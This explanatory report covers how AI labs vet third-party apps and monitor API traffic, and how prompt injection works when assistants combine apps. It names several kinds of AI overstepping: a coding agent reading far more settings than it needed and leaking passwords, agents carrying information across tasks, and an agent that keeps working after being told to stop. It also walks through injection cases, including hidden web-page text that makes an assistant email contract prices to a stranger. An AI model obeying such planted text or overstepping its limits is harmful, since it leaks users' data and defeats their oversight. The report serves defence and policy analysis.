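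A single registry can also be worse than the average in a given month. OpenClaw is a free AI agent that runs on users' own computers, and ClawHub is its public registry of skills. In early February 2026, the security company Koi reported that 341 of the 2,857 ClawHub skills it had checked, or 12%, were malicious. Koi sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them, but it published details of how they worked. It traced 335 of the 341 to a single campaign. The skills claimed to do something useful but told people to install another program first. On Macs, that program stole passwords and other private data.

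At the time, publishing on ClawHub required little more than a GitHub account that was at least a week old, so one group could fill the registry with variations on the same trick. OpenClaw soon began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for known malware. Such scans are good at detecting copies of a known malicious program, but worse at detecting a skill that relies only on plausible text telling the user to download something.

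Both labs now scan skills before listing them, and OpenAI won't accept public submissions with lifecycle hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments. A campaign like the one on ClawHub would have to pass these scans, and it would also need verified identities to get into OpenAI's directory. It would probably be much smaller, although someone with a stolen or rented identity might still get through.

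### What Apple's reviewers catch and miss

Apple has reviewed apps since 2008. It says its review team has more than 500 people and examined about 132,500 apps a week in 2023. In 2024 the team considered more than 7.7 million submissions and rejected more than 1.9 million, or about a quarter. Many of these were updates, and developers often fixed a problem and resubmitted the same app, so the number of apps Apple permanently turned away was smaller than 1.9 million.

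Split among 500 reviewers, 132,500 apps a week comes to 265 each, or about nine minutes per app in a 40-hour week. Software does part of the work, and a small update needs less attention than a new banking app, but nine minutes isn't long enough to explore a complicated product. Apple says it reviews 90% of submissions within 24 hours, much faster than the one to two weeks that the frustrated developer described for OpenAI.

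Some fraudulent apps pass review. In 2021 the Washington Post examined the 1,000 highest-earning apps in Apple's store and judged nearly 2% of them to be scams, which had taken an estimated $48 million from customers. These apps were among the most visible in the store, and Apple had collected its commission on their sales.

Apple also has trouble with changes developers make after approval. In August 2020 Epic Games submitted an update to its game Fortnite that contained a hidden way for players to pay Epic directly and avoid Apple's commission, and Apple's reviewers approved it. Ten days later Epic switched the feature on from its own servers, and Apple removed the game within hours. Epic wanted people to notice the change, but a developer who planned to steal data would have tried to hide it.

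Apple had an advantage even in that case, because the copy its reviewers received already contained the hidden feature. Much of an iPhone app's code is in the file that Apple inspects, and the phone restricts what the app can reach. OpenAI's reviewers don't have a comparable file containing the code that runs on an app's server.

OpenAI has far fewer products to check than Apple. At Apple's pace, 500 reviewers would get through 4,000 apps in about an hour and a quarter, so OpenAI could be much more thorough. If a reviewer spent a full day on each app, checking all 4,000 would take about a year's work for 18 people. At $1,000 a day, this would cost $4 million, a tiny amount next to OpenAI's sales. OpenAI may already employ more reviewers than that, but neither it nor Anthropic appears to publish how many reviewers it has or what share of apps it rejects.

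### Whether a lab should choose what gets in

The main argument for a curated directory is that ordinary users can check very little themselves. Someone planning a trip has no practical way to inspect Harbour's server or to know whether the app comes from Harbour. A lab can check the company's identity once on behalf of all users. OpenAI refuses most unofficial connectors to other companies' services, and Anthropic expects developers to use their own services or ones they have permission to use. Both rules make it harder for an impostor to offer a fake Harbour app. Even weak tests make it harder to carry out an attack that depends on publishing hundreds of copies.

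The same rules give the lab and established companies a lot of power. If Harbour refuses to make an app for ChatGPT, an independent programmer generally can't publish an unofficial one, however safe it is. OpenAI also expects apps to do things that its own products can't already do, so a good spreadsheet tool could have more trouble qualifying after OpenAI adds spreadsheets to ChatGPT. This quality standard keeps out pointless duplicates, but it also protects OpenAI's products from competition.

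Open registries avoid this problem and let people try things that no large company has thought of. As a middle course, the official MCP registry checks that publishers control the names they use but leaves security checks to the companies and directories that build on it. Labs, hospitals and hobbyists can then decide for themselves which servers to trust. This suits people who can read code or have a security team to do it for them, but it would be a poor default for the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT.

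The labs already combine the two approaches, because users can add some servers by entering a web address without using the directory. Anthropic describes how a company can list a version with safe settings and give large customers a separate address for one with broader permissions. The most powerful version may then never go through the directory's review. This is reasonable if the customer's own specialists examine it. It is more worrying when an ordinary user follows a website's instructions to paste in an address. A stricter directory could make this more common by excluding products that people want.

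For a consumer assistant, I expect a curated directory with a clearly marked way to install unlisted apps to do less harm than an open registry. But reviewing an app before listing it is not enough when the software can change every day. A lab could limit what a newly listed app can do, and allow riskier actions only after the app has behaved well for several months in tests from accounts its developer can't recognise. An attacker could still wait, but each attack would take months to prepare instead of an afternoon.

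Labs could also make their listings as easy to study as those in the open registries. Most of the studies above were possible because outsiders could collect and examine thousands of listings. OpenAI and Anthropic could let researchers download every tool description in their directories, with a record of when each one changed. Researchers could then look for hidden instructions and mislabelled tools without having to get past the lab's defences against automated browsing. Yan, Yu and colleagues had to simulate mouse clicks to get past such defences.

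## What a lab can see of products built on its models

Once an app is in use, a lab learns about most problems by watching how people use its model. How much it can see depends on how they get access to the model. A student who types a question into ChatGPT is OpenAI's own customer. If she types it into the $15 study app, OpenAI may receive the question without learning who she is. If the app runs on a model that the app's developer downloaded, OpenAI receives nothing.

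Labs look for misuse with classifiers, which are programs that sort text, for example by how likely it is to be a request for help with a weapon. The table compares six routes from a lab's model to a user, with Amazon as the example of a cloud company.

| Route | Who holds the logs | Who knows the end user | Who runs the classifiers | Who can stop a session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own assistant | The lab | The lab | The lab | The lab |
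| Assistant app | The lab has the conversation, and the developer has what its server received | The lab, and the developer if the user logs in | The lab | The lab, while the developer can refuse calls to its own tools |
| API product | The lab, usually for up to 30 days, and the developer if it chooses | The developer | The lab, and the developer if it adds its own | The lab or the developer |
| API product with zero data retention | The developer, if it chooses | The developer | The lab, usually on one request at a time | The lab or the developer |
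| Model resold by Amazon | Amazon, for some models | The developer | Amazon on stored traffic, and Anthropic says its real-time classifiers cover all Claude traffic | Amazon or the developer, and the lab if its classifiers block a request |
| Downloadable weights | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the product | Whoever runs the model, if anyone | Whoever runs the model |

Suppose a 13-year-old asks the study app how to make something that explodes. OpenAI's classifier may catch the request, but OpenAI can do little more than block it or warn the developer. The developer knows which school the student attends and could call a teacher, but may not have noticed the request.

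### What the labs keep

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse. It keeps them longer if the law requires that or if OpenAI needs them to protect someone from harm. The logs can include prompts, answers and the classifiers' results. If a parent complains in March about an answer that the study app gave in January, OpenAI will probably have deleted the log.

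OpenAI approves some customers for zero data retention, which means it doesn't keep their prompts or answers after processing a request. It makes these customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its rules. OpenAI is least able to check these customers' products, so it relies on the developers' own monitoring more than it does for other products.

Zero data retention has exceptions. If OpenAI's software flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to check. OpenAI can also, with written notice, withdraw zero retention from a customer for a particular model if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Its staff may then read content that the classifiers flag. Some features never qualify for zero retention, including OpenAI's interface for building agents. Zero retention also doesn't cover data that the model sends to an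 outside MCP server, so a scheduling tool used by a hospital could still store patients' details for years.

Anthropic became stricter about data retention in June 2026, when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is available to far more customers. Anthropic required every customer, including those who already had zero retention, to let it or a cloud company store prompts and answers from these models for at least 30 days. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models under this rule, all versions of Fable or Mythos. Eligible customers can still get zero retention with other Claude models.

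According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, none of its employees can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when software flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. The new rule changed nothing for people with a personal Claude account, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

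### When a cloud company sells the model

Amazon sells other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. In June, InfoQ (2026) reported that customers who wanted Fable 5 on Bedrock had to let their data leave Amazon's systems. The makers of every earlier model on Bedrock had never seen that data, and InfoQ noted that this guarantee had helped Bedrock pass companies' security reviews.

The arrangement didn't last, and by July Anthropic was telling Bedrock customers that their data would stay with Amazon. In November, *Data retention*, published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, stated that Amazon didn't share any customer content with model makers. Anthropic still requires human review as a condition of access to Fable, so Amazon's staff do the reviewing.

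What Amazon stores depends on the model, according to the same page and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

| Model on Bedrock | What Amazon stores to detect abuse | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | Software, and sometimes Amazon's staff if a classifier flags something |
| Most OpenAI models | Flagged prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | Software |
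| Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | Nobody |

If Amazon suspects a violation, it can email the customer to ask what they are using the model for. It can suspend customers who break the rules or don't answer.

Anthropic says its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems apply to all traffic, so it still has some control over Claude on Bedrock. But it may need Amazon's help to investigate anything odd it notices. This affects many customers, because cloud companies bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. Some of these customers may instead use Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service where Anthropic handles the stored data itself. Because Amazon keeps a fee on Claude sales, it loses money when it suspends a paying customer, just as Anthropic would.

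When a lab releases a model's weights for download, it has no traffic to monitor. A company can run OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, on its own computers or rent them from a host such as Amazon, which exempts them from its storage rule for OpenAI models. A host can still do its own checks, but a developer that dislikes them can switch to another host or run the model itself.

### Knowing the customer

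A lab's first tool is its contract with the developer. The study app's maker accepts OpenAI's usage policy when it opens an API account, and it has to keep its students within those rules. The contract gives OpenAI the right to act against violations, but OpenAI still has to detect them.

OpenAI began checking some API customers' identities in April 2025. According to its *API Organization Verification*, a business may have to supply its registered name, address and official documents, and an individual may have to photograph a government ID and take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to open accounts in bulk.

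OpenAI asks for these checks only for certain products, models and features, and a company that fails can keep using what it already had. An analyst told IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI's method was simple but verified organisations, not their individual users. A verified company can therefore have thousands of customers whom nobody has checked.

OpenAI asks developers to attach a safety identifier to each request so that it can tell a product's users apart. The identifier is a code for one user, which the developer can make by scrambling the person's email address. OpenAI can then see that forty suspicious requests came from the same person without learning that person's name. If it is confident that the person broke the rules, it can block that code without blocking the product's other users. But OpenAI warns that it can't currently unblock a code, so a mistake is hard to undo.

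Developers don't have to send identifiers, but OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that if suspicious hacking activity comes from a product that doesn't send them, the whole organisation may temporarily lose access to certain models. The identifiers are only as reliable as the developer's own accounts. If the study app lets a blocked student sign up again with a new email address, the student will look like a new user to OpenAI.

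Some developers buy access through an intermediary such as OpenRouter. OpenRouter passes on a scrambled identity for each user if the developer supplies one. Otherwise, all of that developer's requests appear to come from the same user.

The classifiers work even when a request has no identifier. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has sorted API requests by risk and restricted users over suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. It may hold back an answer while it runs more checks. If an organisation repeatedly crosses a high threshold, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

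### Why the context goes missing

A model might receive a request to write an email from a bank asking a customer to confirm her password. The request could come from a fraudster or from a company that trains office workers to spot fraud, and the classifier receives the same words in either case.

When a developer's product sends a request for a phishing email, the lab can usually see the developer's standing instructions, which may describe the product as a training course. This is a useful clue, but the developer writes the instructions, and a fraudster can claim to run a training course too. The lab also can't see whether the developer then puts the email in a quiz or sends it to 10,000 strangers.

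A product can also divide its work among models from several labs. One model might choose the recipients, another might write the message, and a third might make the picture, so no single lab would see all three steps. Criminals and propagandists also combine models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who did this.

Companies elsewhere in the chain can sometimes see misuse that the labs miss. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams. Although ChatGPT is OpenAI's own product and OpenAI had the conversations and accounts, it began investigating only after a lead from WhatsApp, which was closer to the victims.

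### The FoloToy teddy bear

Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy, ran on OpenAI's models in November 2025. Researchers from PIRG, an American consumer group, tested it along with three other AI toys and discovered its unsafe responses by talking to it. According to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), the bear explained how to find and light matches and discussed sex in depth when the researchers brought it up. AFP reports that some of the conversations lasted up to an hour and that Kumma asked about the user's sexual preferences.

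By 14 November, OpenAI had told PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy. Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* quotes OpenAI as saying that its rules on protecting minors "apply to every developer using our API, and we monitor and enforce them". In the press accounts, OpenAI acted after PIRG reported the problem, though it may have had earlier warnings that it didn't mention.

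Much of what Kumma said would have been unremarkable in another product. A camping app can explain how to light a match, and an app for adults can discuss sex. OpenAI's monitoring could detect the problem only if it accounted for the listener being a child. OpenAI may well have had that information. FoloToy must have told the model somehow to act as a toy bear, and if it did so in its standing instructions, OpenAI received them with every request. A classifier that checked each answer without those instructions could easily have missed the problem.

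FoloToy stopped selling Kumma and its other AI toys and began a safety audit. Fox News reported that the company later put the bear back on sale with what it called better filters. AFP, citing FoloToy's website, reported that Kumma had moved to Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. OpenAI's suspension therefore kept the toy off the market only briefly and left OpenAI unable to see what the bear told children. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, said in CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025) that removing one product was "far from a systemic fix".

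A lab could copy PIRG's method. If a toy costs $100 and a tester costs $400 a day, buying 200 toys and testing each for a day would cost $100,000. The lab would first have to know which of its customers make toys. When OpenAI verifies a business, it already asks for accurate information about the company's activities or its intended use of the models, so it could also ask whether children will use the product.

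### The extraction of Claude's answers

FoloToy used its own name, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described customers who hid theirs. It accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies allegedly wanted Claude's answers for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's output. Labs often do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbade these companies to do it with Claude, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

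Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look strange for a business customer. Many of the requests also seemed harmless on their own. The pattern became clear when Anthropic compared accounts and found requests for the same narrow set of skills coming from many of them.

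The traffic came through cloud companies as well as Anthropic's own API, so no one company could see all of it. In some cases, other companies that had noticed the same actors helped confirm Anthropic's findings. Anthropic responded by building new classifiers, sharing technical information with other labs and cloud companies, and tightening its checks on educational, start-up and security-research accounts.

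Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day. Anthropic presents this as a success for its monitoring, and it did learn a lot, but MiniMax still got more than 13 million exchanges.

All these numbers come from Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) reported them as allegations. Anthropic competes with the three companies, and it used the case to argue for export limits on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. It didn't publish evidence that would let outsiders check who was behind the accounts. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the other companies' models improved.

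### What the labs' threat reports count

The labs report publicly on some of the misuse they find. A September report by Anthropic (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, scams, surveillance and biological misuse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic banned the accounts in every case.

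Except for one distillation case, all of this misuse involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, Anthropic's less powerful models. Eligible customers can still use those models with zero retention, so Anthropic stores the most data for the models that appear least often in its report. It has some good reasons for this. Fable came out in June, so attackers had less than three months of the period to try it. Fable's safeguards and logs may also have deterred some of them. Misuse of a more capable model can also do more damage in a single case.

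Another Anthropic report examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The report covers only accounts with enough detail to study the attackers' methods, so 832 is not the total. Anthropic (2025) counted 690,000 accounts banned for all kinds of violations in the first half of 2025, and 35,000 appeals, or about one for every 20 bans. The count doesn't separate serious misuse from minor violations or show how much Anthropic missed.

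OpenAI's reports have a similar limit. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of banned accounts that probably came from China. Both clusters used ChatGPT, as did the scammers in Cambodia. OpenAI sees far more of what happens in ChatGPT than in products other companies build on its models, so it would find more misuse in ChatGPT even if misuse were equally common in both. Criminals may also prefer ChatGPT because it is easy to use.

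### How much a lab should store

Anthropic's main argument for keeping logs is that some misuse appears only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. A thief with a bank employee's login might send requests that look normal one at a time but make no sense for that employee. A classifier that checks each request without a record of earlier ones will often miss both.

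OpenAI agrees that the most serious risks may not show in a single exchange. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds the example of an agent that keeps working after the user has told it to stop. The software can detect this only if it has a record of the instruction to stop.

Customers have strong reasons to object to a lab storing their prompts. A bank's prompts may describe an unannounced merger, and a law firm's may quote privileged letters. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many customers work under rules about who may see such material. If another company stores it, these customers may have to notify their own clients and rewrite contracts. Stored data can also leak, and a court can demand it.

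Customers that compete with a lab also worry that it will learn from their traffic. A month of requests from Notion would be very useful to people building document features for ChatGPT. OpenAI says it doesn't train on API data without permission, and Anthropic makes a similar promise for business data, but a lab could learn from a competitor's traffic without training on it. Monitoring also flags innocent people. OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity checks may sometimes flag legitimate research.

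Both labs have looked for a way to detect patterns without their employees reading the content. On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps its prompts and answers on its own systems, or OpenAI stores them under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's software searches them for patterns. If it finds something, the customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category and severity of the problem, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the customer.

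Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two labs' positions. About two weeks later, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers. Customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software searches the logs and sends any warnings directly to the customer, whose staff investigate.

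Both systems work well for a bank with a stolen login, because the bank wants to catch the thief. They work much less well when the customer is dishonest or careless. If FoloToy had used Anthropic's system, the warnings about its bear might have gone to FoloToy itself. OpenAI's system would at least give OpenAI a signal, but a category and a severity rating may not be enough to tell whether a user is committing fraud or training people about it. Neither announcement explains how the software would connect traffic from customers who appear unrelated, as Anthropic had to do in the extraction case.

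Labs can reduce these problems by choosing which customers get zero retention. A bank with a known address and a regulator is a much smaller risk than an account opened yesterday. Both labs limit zero retention to approved or eligible customers, though someone can still steal an approved customer's login.

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1 After Enterprise* (Willing, 2026) reported that Anthropic was backing away from its data retention rule after pushback from customers. The headline overstates the change, because 30 days was still the default for all six models in November. Eligible customers could use Fable with zero retention for their own internal business applications while they waited for the new system. On Bedrock, this exception lasts until 31 December 2026, after which Amazon will again store all of their Fable traffic for up to 30 days.

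The episode still shows how competition affects monitoring. If one lab demands logs and its rival doesn't, a bank can take its business to the rival. That gave both labs a reason to invest in more private forms of detection, which may turn out well for everyone. But competition could also lead a lab to store less data before it knows whether the replacement works. Neither announcement included figures on how much misuse the new systems catch.

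## What goes wrong when an assistant combines several apps

Reviewers usually test apps one at a time, but some failures appear only when an assistant uses several apps together. Harbour's hotel app and the user's mail app may both be honest and well built, but if ChatGPT reads a guest review with hidden instructions in it, the review's author may be able to make ChatGPT send an email. A reviewer who tested either app alone would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI can't test every combination, because 4,000 apps form about 8 million pairs and more than 10 billion groups of three.

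### Willison's three conditions

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a simple test for dangerous combinations. An assistant can leak data to an attacker if it can access private data, reads text a stranger could have written, and can send data out.

The leak stops if the assistant loses access to private data, exposure to strangers' content, or the ability to send information out. An assistant that reads private files and strangers' emails but can't send anything may still give a bad answer, but it can't leak the files. An assistant that browses the web and sends email but has no private data has nothing to leak.

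Some ways of sending data out are easy to overlook. A tool that only reads web pages can leak information, because a page's address can contain data and the page's owner receives that address when the tool opens the page. A single app can also meet all three conditions. A mail app, for example, holds private messages, receives text from anyone who knows the user's email address, and sends email.

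This kind of attack, called prompt injection, works because the model receives the user's request, the web page and the email as one sequence of tokens and can't reliably identify whose instructions to follow. Willison helped coin the term in 2022, after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. He distinguishes prompt injection, whose victim is usually the user, from jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into breaking its own rules.

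### One leak and the people who could have stopped it

Suppose a buyer at a furniture company asks her assistant to compare a supplier's web page with the company's current contract, which is in a document app, and email a summary to her manager. A stranger has added instructions to the web page for AI assistants to send the contract's prices to an outside address. The assistant sends the prices, then emails the manager a good summary.

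| Party | What it could see | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Document app's developer | A request for a file from someone allowed to read it | Let the buyer share one folder instead of everything |
| Mail app's developer | Two ordinary emails | Hold messages to addresses she had never used |
| Web page's owner | A visit to the page | Remove the stranger's text |
| The lab | The request, the contract, the web page and both emails | Stop the email to the outside address, or ask her first |
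| The buyer | The summary, and an approval card if the assistant showed one | Check the recipient and refuse |

The lab was in the best position to prevent this, because only it could see every step. The developers could have limited the damage by having the mail app hold every message to a new address, but that would constantly annoy people. The buyer could have stopped the leak only if the assistant had asked her and she had read the card carefully.

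Willison thinks vendors can't protect users who choose their own combination of tools. He points out that vendors have usually fixed leaks in their own products by closing the route the data took, but MCP encourages users to add new routes. His conclusion seems too pessimistic for ChatGPT's directory. OpenAI may not know in advance which apps a user will combine, but it runs the assistant that connects them, so it can apply a rule to any combination.

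### How often the attacks work

The largest public test of AI agents ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes how nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models. In one of the 44 simulated settings, the agent was a medical assistant with access to patients' records. Participants tried to make the agents leak confidential data, take forbidden actions, produce banned content or adopt goals that conflicted with their instructions.

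Attackers made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly. Attacks typed directly into the chat had an average success rate of 5.7%, compared with 27.1% for attacks hidden in outside material such as a web page or a log file. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for hidden ones. These rates count successes per session rather than per attempt, which is probably why they are higher than the 3.4% of all attempts that succeeded.

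The researchers then tried 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models. Attackers could produce 20% to 60% of the unwanted behaviours with one try, depending on the model, and nearly all of them with ten tries on most models.

Companies have since replaced those models. A follow-up competition tested 13 newer ones and also required attackers to keep the user from noticing. In one scenario, the attacker had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that used tools, as ChatGPT does with apps, than against agents that wrote code.

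The competition gave attackers some unrealistic advantages. They saw the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a criminal would have to guess. But they had only one turn to succeed, while a criminal could keep sending emails.

Gray Swan, the security company that ran both competitions, also turns successful attacks into tests for new models. The labs report some of the results in system cards, the safety reports they publish with their models.

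| Test | What counts as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 competition, hidden attacks | A success in one session | 27.1% on average |
| Follow-up competition | A single attempt that also fools the user | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | At least one success in 15 attempts | Opus 5 2.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% |
| OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | At least one success in 15 attempts | Astra 8.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 27.0% |

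The Anthropic figures come from *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026), and the Astra figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had different results in the two tests, so they differed in difficulty or settings. If Astra's rate had changed in the same proportion as Sol's, it would have been about 6% in Anthropic's test, three times Opus 5's rate. This is only a rough guess, because the two sets of attacks may have suited different models.

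Gray Swan's method of building attacks can also favour some models. Its automated attacker, Shade, learned by attacking Claude models, so it may be worse at finding other models' weaknesses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which used Shade to test another model, therefore advises caution when comparing results across models.

Results for a single model can vary just as much. VentureBeat reports that in one coding test, none of 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

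Newer models seem much better at resisting these attacks, though. In Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That result is for Anthropic's own software, so outside developers' products may do worse if they lack the same safeguards.

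### Leaks in real products

Many of the best-documented leaks come from security researchers who broke into products to show it was possible. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (2026) collects some of them.

In September 2025 Noma Security showed how to get data out of Salesforce's AI agent, which helps companies manage their customers. The researchers hid instructions in an online contact form. When a salesperson asked the agent about that enquiry, it sent other potential customers' details to the researchers' server. Salesforce was supposed to block untrusted addresses, but the registration of one address on its trusted list had expired, and the researchers had bought that address. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped the agent from creating links to untrusted addresses.

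In July 2026 the researcher Ayush Paul got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer, which it had remembered from earlier conversations. Anthropic had restricted Claude to web addresses that came from the user, from a search, or from links on pages it had already opened. Paul used the links on those pages to get the information out. Anthropic said it had already found the flaw itself. It stopped Claude from following such links, which fixed the leak but made Claude a little worse at browsing.

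Data can also leak without an attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a settings file and read far more of the computer's settings than it needed. Over ten sessions, it exposed working passwords and access codes for a personnel system to an outside AI service. The company also contributed to the leak by leaving working passwords where the assistant could read them. The account comes from a security vendor, which benefits when companies worry about such leaks.

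Attackers are catching up with researchers. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to attack AI agents this way. The month before, four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026).

### What each defence costs

**Permissions for each app** limit what an attacker can reach. If the furniture buyer had let the assistant read only one folder of public price lists, the assistant could not have leaked the contract, but it also could not have compared the contract with the supplier's prices. *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?* (Antipov, 2026) reports that about a third of Claude and ChatGPT connectors changed their permissions within six weeks, so a user who checked every connector in June could have faced different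 risks by August.

Most permission settings treat each app separately, so someone can allow a document app to read and a mail app to send without noticing that together they let an assistant email out what it reads. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode addresses this by restricting the ways data can leave ChatGPT. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*, it blocks live access to connected apps and stops ChatGPT from changing anything through them. It also turns off agent mode and deep research, a feature that searches many sources to write a report, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*. In company workspaces, administrators can choose which apps stay available.

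Willison likes Lockdown Mode because it relies on fixed rules rather than on a model's judgement. But it removes much of what makes a platform useful. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, says it is "not meant for everyone" and recommends it for people at higher risk. Users can turn it off for a single chat when they need the missing features, but this removes the protection in the chats that need it most.

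**Asking for confirmation** keeps the features but takes up the user's time. In OpenAI's workplace tests, telling GPT-5.6 Sol when to stop and ask reduced its rate of unwanted outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's rate was already much lower, and the instructions reduced it only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Astra's rate of data leaks barely changed, going from 4.3% to 4.5%. OpenAI used ambiguous requests and complicated permissions to provoke mistakes, so these figures cover unwanted actions in general rather than prompt injection alone.

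People also get used to clicking "approve". In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked them to approve its commands. At one point, the researchers replaced a command with a clearly dangerous one, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic says its auto mode, in which software checks the commands instead, would have blocked 89%. Paid testers may be less careful with a study's files than with their own, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. But the difference is so large that a person's approval looks like weak protection against a rare attack.

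A company also has to decide which actions need approval. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. In May 2026, researchers showed that opening such a message could leak links that let an attacker download the user's files.

**Isolating untrusted text** avoids most of these questions. In the furniture example, one model with no access to other apps could read the supplier's page and fill in a form that accepts only numbers. A second model would write the email using those numbers, without ever reading the page. The stranger could still put a false price on the page, but the form could not carry an instruction to send the contract somewhere.

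Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs of this kind because some attacks worked on many models with only small changes. One family of attacks succeeded in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on nine models. Microsoft has developed a related system called FIDES, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. It controls how information moves through an agent, so blocking an attack doesn't depend on a model recognising it.

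An assistant that never follows instructions from outside text is less flexible. For example, it can't follow a colleague's emailed directions for filling in an expense report. Developers also have to decide in advance what each form can hold, which is manageable for prices but difficult when someone wants help with "everything in my inbox".

**Spending limits** reduce the money lost if an attack succeeds. Willison recommends giving coding agents only login keys for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that someone who steals a key can't run up a huge bill. A shopper could similarly let an assistant spend at most $100 a month, but the assistant would then have to stop and ask before buying a $120 train ticket. Spending limits also don't prevent data theft, since sending an attacker a confidential contract costs nothing.

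### Why always-on agents and payments raise the stakes

An attacker gets one chance when a user asks an assistant about one web page, but OpenAI's dots read new email day and night, so an attacker can keep trying while the user is asleep. If ten malicious emails arrive every day and each independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one works within a year is about 31%.

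An attacker can also send the same email to many people. If it works on one dot in 100,000, sending it to a million dots produces ten victims. Human employees fall for fraudulent emails too, but they make different mistakes from one another, whereas every dot runs on the same model. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same model, at least half of the attacks worked again for the Claude and GPT families.

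Strangers will soon be able to reach dots more easily, because OpenAI plans to give each one its own email address, according to Mediasat. A hijacked dot could also try to spend money through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI has extended to US Plus subscribers. Users still approve each purchase, so an attacker has to fool both the user and the dot. If OpenAI lets users approve purchases in advance, a spending limit may be the only safeguard against some bad purchases.

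An assistant that runs for a long time can overstep its limits even without an attacker. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks with different limits on what they could do. Dots overstepped in 8.6% of runs when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten, for example by carrying information from one task to an unrelated one. OpenAI rated these mistakes as moderate and found no severe leaks. Still, someone who uses a dot for both work and family might be upset to find a medical detail in an email to a colleague.

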